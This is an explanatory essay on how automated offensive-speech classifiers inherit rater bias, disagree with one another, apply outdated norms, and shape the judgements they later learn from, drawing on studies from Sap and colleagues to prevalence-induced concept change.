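The team studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in the dialect. The higher the estimate, the more often raters had called the tweet offensive, with a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection.

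A classifier trained on the smaller collection reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English and 9.0 per cent of those in English typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the dialect tweets, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Both figures can be true only if raters had labelled nearly nine in ten of the dialect tweets offensive, so that the classifier was right about most of them even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the rest. The collection's makers had found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which helps to explain why so few were inoffensive. An operator that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on the dialect tweets and missed its higher rate of false flags.

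On a separate sample of ordinary tweets, classifiers trained on the two collections labelled dialect tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as other tweets. Sap and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison assumes tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

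Sap and colleagues then had new raters judge 1,351 tweets to test whether extra information would change the ratings. Some raters saw only the text, some also learned the tweet's likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Raters judged that a dialect tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of ratings with the text alone, 33.1 per cent with the dialect and 30.1 per cent with the prompt about race. They found the tweet personally offensive in 26.9 per cent of ratings with the text alone and 18.0 per cent with the prompt about race.

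Part of the dialect gap is therefore a mistake that raters correct once they have the right facts. That part is evidence that classifiers are unfair, but not that the bounds of acceptable speech are contested, because raters who change their minds on learning what a phrase means were not disagreeing about those bounds. An operator can reduce such mistakes by hiring raters who know the dialect. Facts may not remove the whole gap, because raters still reported potential offence in three in ten ratings. Some of the drop may also have come from raters who had just read about race and wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. In the 2021 study, black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, while conservative and traditionalist raters found them more offensive. Choosing raters by race alone would therefore be a poor remedy.

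Newer systems still have this problem. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four language models by adding explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text. The additions reversed some of the models' classifications of the text as hateful or not, more often for some ethnicities than for others. A reversal is not always an error, because who is speaking can change what a remark means, as with reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that even members of the same group differ in their attitudes to these slurs.

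### What a majority label hides

The same person may also call a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday, so some of the disagreement in a dataset is noise. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to separate this noise from stable differences of opinion, and applied it to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments in which some raters had seen the same comment twice.

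Suppose each answer has a probability *f* of departing from the rater's usual opinion. Two answers by the same person then differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). For one set of closely contested comments, raters who saw a comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which gives *f* = 0.176. Now take a comment from this set that six out of ten raters called toxic. If *s* is the share of raters whose usual opinion is that it is toxic, then

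0.6 = (1 − *f*)*s* + *f*(1 − *s*),

and *s* is about 0.65. Noise had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was.

Gordon and colleagues then imagined a perfect classifier, one that always returns the majority label. On the usual test, which compares it with those same labels, its ROC AUC is 1.0. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they compared the same classifier with each rater's stable opinion instead, its ROC AUC fell to 0.73. When a rater's stable opinion was that a comment was toxic, the majority label matched it only about half the time.

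A real model of a popular design scored 0.973 on the usual test and 0.726 on the new one. The second score is almost as high as the perfect classifier's, so better software could hardly have raised it. The remaining errors came from giving the same verdict to people who disagree about what it should be.

The method only partly corrects for noise. On comments that some raters had judged at least three times, it brought the measured accuracy 27.4 per cent closer to the value that those repeated answers implied. Even so, the results differ sharply from those on less contested tasks. A classifier that always predicted the majority label agreed with 99.7 per cent of stable opinions about which sense of a word a sentence uses, and with 79.5 per cent about how suitable web pages are for children. Stable disagreement can still be unreasonable, since a person can be consistently mistaken, as the dialect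 experiment shows. But it rules out the simplest defence of majority labels, that they merely average away careless answers.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar amount of disagreement in HateXplain, a popular set of social media posts that raters sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7 per cent of its 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts. On 405 of these, every rater objected to the post, but they differed over whether it was hate speech or merely offensive, a distinction that matters to a platform that removes only hate speech. On the other 545, at least one rater considered the post normal and at least one did not.

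### Seven systems and the same sentences

Few platforms collect their own labels. Many buy or borrow a finished system and so adopt a standard set by someone else. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much the choice of system matters by testing seven: Perspective, the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Newer models have since replaced several of these.

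They generated over 1.3 million sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a phrase such as "are criminals". Most ended with a call to action, ranging from protest to extermination. Because every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, any difference in a system's scores between groups came from the group's name. The list included races, religions and sexual orientations, but also Republicans, college students and anti-vaxxers, and it used both slurs and neutral names. They also used positive and neutral sentences to test which systems flagged harmless text.

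Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed widely for the same sentences. The table gives two groups as examples.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

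Comparing scores across rows can mislead because they do not all measure the same thing. The language models rated how hateful a sentence was from 1 to 10, the moderation services reported their confidence that it broke a rule, and Perspective predicted how readers would react. A score of 0.5 might therefore count as hateful in one system and acceptable in another. Comparing the two columns within a row avoids this problem. OpenAI's service scored an attack on Christians nearly twice as high as the same attack on "woke people", while Mistral's gave the two similar scores.

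The systems also differed in which sentences they flagged. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the results that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. OpenAI's average score for attacks on "woke people" was thus close to its cut-off, while Mistral's was far above its own. The general language models had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians at a score of about 0.4 but sentences about Asians only at about 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever score they gave it.

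The services' scores differed just as sharply for sentences that praised people. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Someone might defend either result, since praise for the Klan offends many people but the sentence attacks nobody.

Unequal scores can be appropriate. Across the systems, attacks on people for their sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and attacks on interest groups such as animal rights activists averaged 0.500. Many definitions of hate speech, including the one that Fasching and Lelkes use, cover only characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation, and a system that follows such a definition should score the two kinds of attack differently. Whether political opinions deserve the same protection as religion is disputed. In a statement from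 the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Lelkes said that the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". His claim fits the evidence if platforms act on the systems' classifications, but the study did not examine any real platform, and its template-based sentences lack the context and coded language of real posts. An audit of commercial services described in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* also found that performance varied with the speaker and the target.

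Fasching and Lelkes did not trace the differences between models back to raters, and the companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to do so. The researchers did rule out the choice of prompt as the cause. Before the main test, they tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, varying the length of the instructions, the definition of hate speech and the scoring scale. Each language model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it received, with an agreement above 0.9, while the models still disagreed with one another.

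## Does a classifier keep applying old norms after people have changed their minds?

Binns and colleagues also claim that a classifier would apply past judgements to future posts even in a community that agreed about every label. In one sense this has to be true, because a classifier that nobody updates gives the same text the same score in 2026 as in 2017. How much this matters depends on how far people's judgements have changed since then and whether the operator notices.

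### New words and changed minds

A classifier can fall out of date through language change, when vocabulary shifts, or through norm change, when people's judgements do. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that became a political insult. A classifier that recognises only the older meaning will miss the insult. An example of norm change is a joke about a colleague's accent that a forum's members found harmless ten years ago and find offensive now.

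The program can learn about "gammon" from new examples labelled by the old standard, but it will classify the joke differently only if somebody decides that the standard has changed.

Researchers can separate changes in norms from changes in language by asking people to judge the same posts years apart. Most studies of ageing classifiers instead collect posts from several years and label them all at once. This applies one standard to every post, so it can measure changes in language but not whether people have changed their minds.

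### Twenty models and six years of comments

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including Perspective and GPT-4o, on Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. They scored each year separately with a measure called F1. If TP is the number of attacks a model catches, FP the number of harmless comments it wrongly flags and FN the number of attacks it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 ranges from 0 for a model that catches no hateful comments to 1 for a perfect model. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't count harmless comments that the model correctly leaves alone. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful comments from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. Its F1 for harmless comments was 0.74 in both years.

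GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than the newest comment, so this result is not evidence that the model had fallen behind the times. The result cannot show norm change either, because the labels were all made within a single year. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, collected comments up to 31 August 2022 and published the labelled set in July 2023. Their 14 raters did all the labelling between those dates, following one set of guidelines that they were told to apply in place of their own beliefs. A comment from 2017 was therefore labelled by someone reading it about five years later, and the labels would not record any change in what Reddit users considered an attack over that time.

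Haber and colleagues' labels record whether a comment attacked an identifiable target, not whether it was hate speech. Only 8.7 per cent of the attacks were aimed at a social group. About 81 per cent of the comments were in Indonesian, and the English version came from Google Translate.

Much of the fall in F1 probably occurred because the later years contained fewer attacks. In Haber and colleagues' full collection, attacks made up 52 per cent of the comments from 2017 and 39 per cent of those from 2022. The drop was apparently steeper in the 3,000 comments used for testing. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on attacks in every year, most likely because it labelled every comment harmless. If so, its F1 on harmless comments equals 2*h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the share of comments that are harmless. Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 then imply that attacks fell from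 about 50 per cent of the test comments to about 29 per cent.

With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81 per cent of attacks in both years, and wrongly flagged about 31 per cent of harmless comments in 2017 and about 36 per cent in 2022. The table shows what its F1 would have been if the rate of wrong flags had also stayed at 31 per cent.

| Per 1,000 comments | 2017 | 2022 |
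|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 290 |
| Attacks caught (81%) | 405 | 235 |
| Attacks missed | 95 | 55 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged (31%) | 155 | 220 |
| F1 on attacks | 0.76 | 0.63 |

By this estimate, most of the drop from 0.76 to 0.60 comes from a change in the mix of comments, and only about 0.03 comes from the model doing worse. A falling share of attacks would also explain why most of the other models got worse on hateful comments and better on harmless ones.

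Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether the models that do best on fixed, undated benchmarks do best on the dated Reddit comments. They compared the models' rankings on four well-known benchmarks with their ranking on the Reddit test, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The correlations lay between −0.15 and −0.28, which suggests that a good score on a fixed benchmark does not predict a good score on the dated comments. But with only about 20 models, the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for one benchmark ran from −0.59 to 0.13, and all four intervals included zero, so the data are consistent with either a moderately reversed ranking or no relationship.

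Their other experiment measures language change more cleanly. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", that kept the meaning the same, so any change of verdict is a mistake about vocabulary. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10 per cent of the sentences, GPT-4o on 9.4 per cent, and Perspective, by then an old design, on only 2.9 per cent. Perspective was also the most accurate.

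### Words with a second meaning

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, followed language change over a much longer period. Their lexicon contains 19 English words that gained a hateful sense while keeping a harmless one, among them "snowflake", "curry", "tart" and "ratchet". They started with more than 20,000 entries in nine lists of abusive words and kept those that occur both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used language models to pick out the words whose standing had changed, and checked these by hand. Another attempt might produce a different list, since two runs of the same model shared only about 20 per cent of their choices.

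Words with both harmless and insulting uses can mislead a classifier in either direction. One trained on old text will interpret "snowflake" as weather even when it is an insult, and one trained on hostile forums may flag a curry recipe as offensive.

While building the lexicon, Franzese and colleagues met the opposite problem to the one Binns and colleagues described. They write that modern language models tend to treat a word that is offensive only today as if it had always been offensive. They blame both the training data, which is mostly recent web text, and later tuning to modern moderation policies. To avoid this, at one stage they hid each word from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions.

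So a classifier built on a recent language model may judge old texts by current norms, in addition to applying outdated norms to new posts. Up-to-date judgements help a platform moderate today's posts. They cause errors when a history forum shares a newspaper cutting from the 1920s, and they make a language model an unreliable guide to how offensive a word used to be. The advantage for moderating new posts also lasts only until norms change again. A model trained in 2026 and still in use in 2031 would apply the judgements of 2026 to both the old cutting and the new posts.

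All 19 words moved from harmless to hateful. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their newspaper sources, which seldom printed abuse and so left the lexicon without reclaimed slurs.

### Asking the public again

Better evidence of norm change comes from broadcasting regulators, which ask the public about the same words every few years. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,501 adults in New Zealand judged 31 words in 12 settings, such as a late-night drama or a breakfast radio show. Of the 26 words that also appeared in the 2021 survey, 15 had become less acceptable, meaning that more people called them totally unacceptable in every setting. Only "mental" had clearly become more acceptable, with the share of people calling it totally unacceptable in every setting falling from 26 to 20 per cent.

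Opinion can also reverse. The share who totally rejected one blasphemy, the name of Jesus combined with a swearword, was 64 per cent in 2013, 55 in 2018, 46 in 2021 and 53 in 2025. A classifier that learned the majority verdict on it in 2018 would have been too strict by 2021 and right again by 2025. Only three of the 26 words, including this one, crossed 50 per cent between 2021 and 2025, all of them upwards. Most of the other changes would not have changed a majority verdict.

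Each survey uses a new sample, so the figures can change as young adults replace older ones, even if no individual changes their mind. A classifier's labels are out of date either way. A bigger limitation is that respondents judged words on television and radio. The setting matters a good deal, since tolerance of strong language grew for reality television but shrank in the other 11 settings.

Britain shows a similar mixture. The Guardian's *Viewers draw the line at racist or transphobic language* reports that attitudes to racist language hardened between 2016 and 2021 while audiences grew more tolerant of swearing. The regulator, Ofcom, has since surveyed the public again. Its *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021), a page updated in October 2026, describes a survey of 4,289 adults covering 183 words and phrases. People still found discriminatory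 language more of a problem than swearing, according to Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026).

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because the change is seldom complete. Many gay people have used "queer" with pride for decades. Yet when the New Zealand survey asked people to name other words they would not accept in a broadcast, some still named "queer", and even "gay". A classifier that labels "queer" offensive is therefore applying a norm that only part of its audience has abandoned.

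Researchers could run the same kind of survey on posts by giving old comments to new raters, but they would have to allow for labels that change when opinions do not. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three people who sorted 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, into positive, negative and neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.98 on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other but 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart, although norms do not change in a day.

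Small panels also add noise. Suppose 60 per cent of a forum's members objected to a comment ten years ago and 60 per cent object now, and the forum asks five random members each time. A majority of the five will object 68 per cent of the time, so the two panels will disagree on 43 per cent of such comments even though nobody has changed their mind. These reversals are equally likely in either direction, whereas a change in norms shifts labels in one direction. A study should therefore compare the share of objections across many similar posts rather than count the labels that flipped.

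### Why an operator may not notice

Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a month, and 2,000 of them contain a mild blasphemy. When raters labelled the training examples, 70 per cent of members found such posts offensive, and the classifier learned to remove them all. Today only 30 per cent of members find them offensive. The classifier, the posts and members' other opinions have not changed, so the classifier still removes all 2,000.

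| | Correct by the old labels | Correct by members' views now |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 posts with the blasphemy | 2,000 | 0 |
| 98,000 other posts | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| Accuracy on all posts | 95% | 93% |

On the posts that people changed their minds about, the classifier has gone from always right to always wrong. Overall accuracy falls by only two points, which is easy to attribute to chance. If the operator checks the classifier against its original test set, accuracy doesn't fall at all, because the test labels are as old as the training labels. The number of removals also stays the same, so a monthly chart of removals would show nothing unusual.

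New labels on a small random sample would do little to reveal the change. About 20 posts in a sample of 1,000 would contain the blasphemy, and their changed labels could be hard to tell apart from labels that changed by chance. The operator would have to look at blasphemous posts separately, which requires already suspecting that opinion about them has changed.

An outdated classifier's mistakes are easier to notice when a community has become stricter, because the posts people now object to are still up and readers can report them. When a community has become more relaxed, the classifier removes posts that people now accept, and only the people who wrote them are likely to complain.

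A swing from 70 to 30 per cent is much larger than any in the New Zealand figures, where no word moved by more than nine points between 2021 and 2025. But the size of the swing matters less than whether it crosses the operator's threshold. Under a majority rule, a fall from 52 to 48 per cent would have made all 2,000 removals wrong. A forum that removes whatever a quarter of its members object to would still be following its own rule at 30 per cent.

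### Retraining

Operators can retrain an outdated classifier, and for some tasks this works well. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a program that predicted which questions would attract engagement on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. When the researchers trained it only once, its ROC AUC fell over 52 weeks from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. When they retrained it every quarter, its performance was much steadier.

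That program got correct answers for free, because its users showed every week which questions engaged them. Using a forum doesn't produce labels for offensiveness in the same way. Likes, replies and reports are poor substitutes, since people reply to remarks that offend them and may report remarks they merely disagree with. An operator has to pay for new judgements and keep the posts it removed, or the new labels will cover only what the old classifier let through.

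The operator also has to choose the raters, and changing them can look like a change in norms. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. If the share of black raters rose between two rounds of labelling, the forum would seem to have become stricter even if nobody's opinion had changed. Using the same mix each time removes that problem but assumes the original mix was right, and the forum's membership may have changed since.

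Finally, somebody has to decide what to do with the old labels. The Stack Exchange researchers retrained on cumulative data, adding new examples to the old ones. For a changed norm this delays the correction. If the training set holds *n* old examples of the blasphemy, to which 70 per cent of raters objected, and *m* new ones, to which 30 per cent did, the classifier learns a share of

(0.7*n* + 0.3*m*) / (*n* + *m*).

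With 2,000 old examples and 500 new ones, the share is 62 per cent, and the classifier keeps removing the posts. The share drops below half only when the new examples outnumber the old. At the lower threshold of 0.425 that Wulczyn and colleagues used for Wikipedia, the forum would need more than twice as many new examples as old ones. The operator could discard the old labels instead, but would first have to judge that they reflect a norm the members have given up, rather than a different panel of annotators or careless answers, and no formula can make that judgment.

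Broadcasting regulators measure public attitudes to offensive language separately from deciding how to apply their rules. Ofcom's *Our research into offensive language on TV and radio* (2021) explains that the findings record what members of the public said and are not the regulator's own views. Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters* (2021), published the same day, said that the regulator did not expect the new findings to fundamentally change how it applied its rules on offensive language. Broadcasters could see both what the public thought and what the regulator had decided, and could object to either.

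A company that retrains its classifier on a schedule can turn the latest raters' opinions into the rule without announcing a change. Perspective's users faced roughly this situation. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified retraining the model. But the later version classified 49 per cent fewer of the rescored test prompts as toxic, and its scores changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking. Without a record of the updates, people outside the company could not tell how much of the difference reflected a new view of what is toxic and how much was a technical correction.

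## How does automatic removal affect what people say and judge later?

Once a classifier removes a kind of post, fresh judgements about it become hard to get. On the forum whose classifier removes every post containing a mild blasphemy, only 30 per cent of members still find the phrase offensive. The program deletes each post as soon as it appears, so hardly anyone reads it and nobody replies that the joke was harmless. Some authors stop using the phrase. When the operator next gathers training examples, it finds plenty of posts that people labelled years ago and very few new ones. The retrained classifier also removes the phrase, and the next round of training has even fewer new examples.

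### Judgements that nobody collects

Statisticians call this problem selective labels, in which people see outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say that past decisions blind us to the true outcome in some cases. The standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses, is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with this problem and cites Binns and colleagues' 2017 paper as its example.

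In moderation, if *s*(*x*) is the score of post *x*, *t* is the threshold and *y* records how readers react, the operator

sees *y* only if *s*(*x*) < *t*.

A model that learns only from the cases it let through can become more confident in a mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which can be told as a story about a bank. There are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay a loan. Nine in ten are type A, but the bank's model favours type B, so the bank lends only to B. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for B while lowering it for A. Each repaid loan to B pushes that number up, so the model becomes more confident that A would default. With complete information about both types, the best setting would have given them the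 same score.

The proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how bad the problem usually is. A model with more parameters could learn about B without changing its predictions about A.

A forum that keeps the text of its deleted posts can show them to members and ask whether they object, whereas a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. If the forum showed 100 of the deleted blasphemies to ten members each, it would get about 300 objections in 1,000 answers and discover that opinion had changed. So the loop develops mainly where an operator relies on signals it gets without asking, such as reports and appeals, or draws its new examples from posts that stayed up. Even a careful operator cannot find out what replies a deleted post would have received, or ask about posts that people decided not to write.

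### Why it is harder to learn that a rule is too strict

Suppose the forum removes 1,000 of these blasphemous posts and 20 of the members who wrote them appeal. Reviewers apply the existing rule, which forbids the phrase. They uphold 18 removals and reverse two, perhaps because the member was quoting somebody else. The operator adds these 20 decisions, 90 per cent of which agree with the classifier, to its training data. If it also counts the 980 removals that nobody appealed as correct, agreement rises to 99.8 per cent. Yet 70 per cent of members don't mind these posts, so under a majority rule all 1,000 should have stayed up.

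Now suppose opinion has moved the other way on jokes about people's accents. The forum's rule allows them, but 70 per cent of members now find them offensive. The forum publishes 1,000 such jokes, and 200 members read each one. Even if only 1 per cent of each joke's offended readers report it, the operator receives 1,400 reports.

| | Blasphemy (removed) | Accent jokes (left up) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
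| Members who disagree with the rule | 70% | 70% |
| Occasions for a complaint | 1,000 removals | 140,000 offended readings |
| Share that lead to a complaint | 2% | 1% |
| Complaints | 20 | 1,400 |

The rule is equally far from members' views in both cases, and authors are twice as likely to complain as offended readers. The operator still gets 70 times as many complaints about the jokes, because a published post has many readers who might complain and a deleted post has only its author.

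Reports can mislead an operator too. If only 30 per cent of members objected to the accent jokes, the forum would still receive 600 reports, thirty times the number of appeals against the blasphemy rule. Readers who didn't mind a joke have no reason to say so, so an operator that counts reports without counting readers will tend to become stricter than its members want.

The asymmetry depends on people being willing to report. Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, notes that users are often reluctant to flag posts because they doubt that flagging will work or be fair. If only one offended reader in 10,000 reported an accent joke, the forum would receive 14 reports, fewer than the 20 appeals. People whose posts are removed may have similar doubts about appealing. Golunova cites the researcher Carolina Are, who described automatic deletions on Instagram and TikTok that came with no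 clear reasons and no adequate way to recover an account.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and an operator would have to replace them with its own records. But a real reversal rate would have the same weakness. It measures whether reviewers think the classifier applied the rule correctly, which is little evidence of whether members still want the rule. A legal right of appeal would bring in more cases, but the weakness would remain as long as reviewers judge them by the existing rule.

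### Predictions that change what they predict

An operator that surveyed its members perfectly might still find its rule confirmed, because the rule can affect what members think. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure the average error of such a model as

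PR(θ) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(Z; θ),

where θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is the penalty for an error, and D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people start acting on that model's predictions. In ordinary training the data are fixed. Here θ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the data used to judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, apply the idea to digital platforms, where a model influences what users do and so changes its own data. They distinguish learning, which means fitting a model to people's behaviour, from steering, which means changing that behaviour.

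Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model repeatedly retrained on the newest data eventually stops changing. They call such a model "stable", meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. A stable model need not be the best overall, since a different model might produce different data and make fewer errors on that data.

Suppose the forum's members find the blasphemy more shocking when they seldom see it, so that 60 per cent object if the forum removes it and 40 per cent object if the forum leaves it up. A forum that starts by removing the phrase surveys its members, finds that most object and keeps removing it. An identical forum that starts by allowing the phrase finds that most do not object and keeps allowing it. Both rules are stable and both operators can truthfully say they are following their members, but the forums differ only because they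 started with different rules.

If rarity had the opposite effect, the rule would never settle. Members would object to the phrase while it was common, the forum would ban it, members would stop minding, and the forum would allow it again. Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires, among other things, that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. A removal threshold can violate that condition, because a tiny change in a post's score can decide whether anybody sees it.

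### What people stop writing

Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that wrongful removals have a chilling effect, in which people who fear a sanction stop discussing sensitive topics, even in ways that the rules allow. She also argues that abuse left online makes people censor themselves, especially women and members of marginalised groups, and that some of them leave.

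Wisniak asserts these effects without measuring them, and their sizes matter for the loop. If few authors change their behaviour, the operator will keep receiving new examples of the forbidden phrase and can have them judged. A platform could measure the effect on authors by comparing people whose posts scored just above the removal threshold with people whose posts scored just below it. The two groups would have written very similar posts, so a difference in what they wrote afterwards would probably be due to the removal.

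Some people keep discussing the topic but change their wording, for example by altering a word's spelling or using an agreed substitute. Wisniak reports that people use this coded language to spread abuse, but also to protect lawful posts, such as documentation of human rights violations. She cites research in which the language model GPT-4o decoded up to 98.5 per cent of altered terms when given context. Filters may therefore catch more coded language in future, including in lawful posts.

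Changes in wording could also distort the evidence about the original word. Suppose 1,000 posts a month contain a reclaimed insult, 800 of them friendly and 200 hostile. If people avoid the filter by using a substitute in three-quarters of the friendly posts but none of the hostile ones, 200 posts of each kind still contain the insult. The hostile share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and a classifier trained on the new posts would associate the word more strongly with hostility. If hostile users switched just as often, the share would stay at 20 per cent. Wisniak's report does not establish which group switches more.

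People who describe their own mistreatment risk having their posts removed, because a post that quotes a threat to expose it contains the same words as the threat. Golunova gives two cases. An algorithm at Meta flagged posts that denounced violence against women as hate speech, and the company removed them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, later reversed the removal. Facebook suspended the Australian feminist activist Clementine Ford several times for exposing sexist threats or answering trolls, while its automated systems left the original messages up. Wisniak reports that researchers have documented excessive moderation in LGBTQ discussion spaces, where people use reclaimed slurs.

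These cases are evidence that such removals happen, but not of how often. Golunova chose hers to criticise automated moderation, so they may not be typical. If the removals are common, they would affect readers as well as authors. Readers who see fewer reports of abuse may think it is rarer than it is, and may be less inclined to support a rule against it.

### What happens to judgement when offensive posts become rare

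Successful moderation changes the mix of posts that people see, and that may change which posts they judge offensive. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Warning them or telling them to be consistent didn't prevent this, and paying them to be consistent only weakened the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

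The effect extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the study closest to moderation, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and that group began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would in fact cause itching.

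If raters behave the same way, a classifier that removes the worst abuse could slowly make a forum stricter without anyone deciding to tighten the rule. The raters would see a milder set of posts and start calling some of them offensive. A classifier retrained on their labels would remove those too, leaving an even milder set. This is an inference, since none of the seven studies tested offensive speech.

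The effect of prevalence on judgement also depends on whether raters find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 study. With feedback after every dot, they called fewer of them blue. The likely reason is that when blue dots are rare, most of the mistakes people hear about are false alarms, so they become more cautious about calling a dot blue.

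Paid raters often get feedback through test questions whose answers the operator already knows. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The researchers included cancerous cells in either 20 or 50 per cent of the test images, and asked workers for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half the test images showed one, and improvements in the labels carried over to the image classifiers trained on them. Offensive posts are also rare, so a forum could probably make its raters stricter or more lenient by changing the mix of test questions, without changing its rules.

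Adding raters does not always help. Epping and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which only one cell in ten was cancerous. Individual participants missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven participants missed even more, because majority voting makes a mistake more likely when most people make it.

The evidence for the 2018 effect is mixed. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) reviewed the research in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* and found that people reliably overlook rare things, while the widening of categories is "more inconsistent and weaker in comparison". They found widening most consistent when people get no feedback, don't know how common the category is and have no clear standard for the right answer. Forum members who report posts often meet all three conditions. Paid raters who answer test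 questions do not, so members and raters could drift in opposite directions.

Attempts to repeat the studies have also had mixed results. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which reruns psychology experiments, failed to replicate a related finding that women call more bodies overweight after seeing many thin ones. It had 201 participants, against 419 in the original, and attributed the failure to a design that rarely showed the ambiguous images. In March 2026 a researcher reported on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks volunteers for replications, that he had reproduced the first dot study's results from its published data. But a student he supervised had failed to replicate the study with new participants online.

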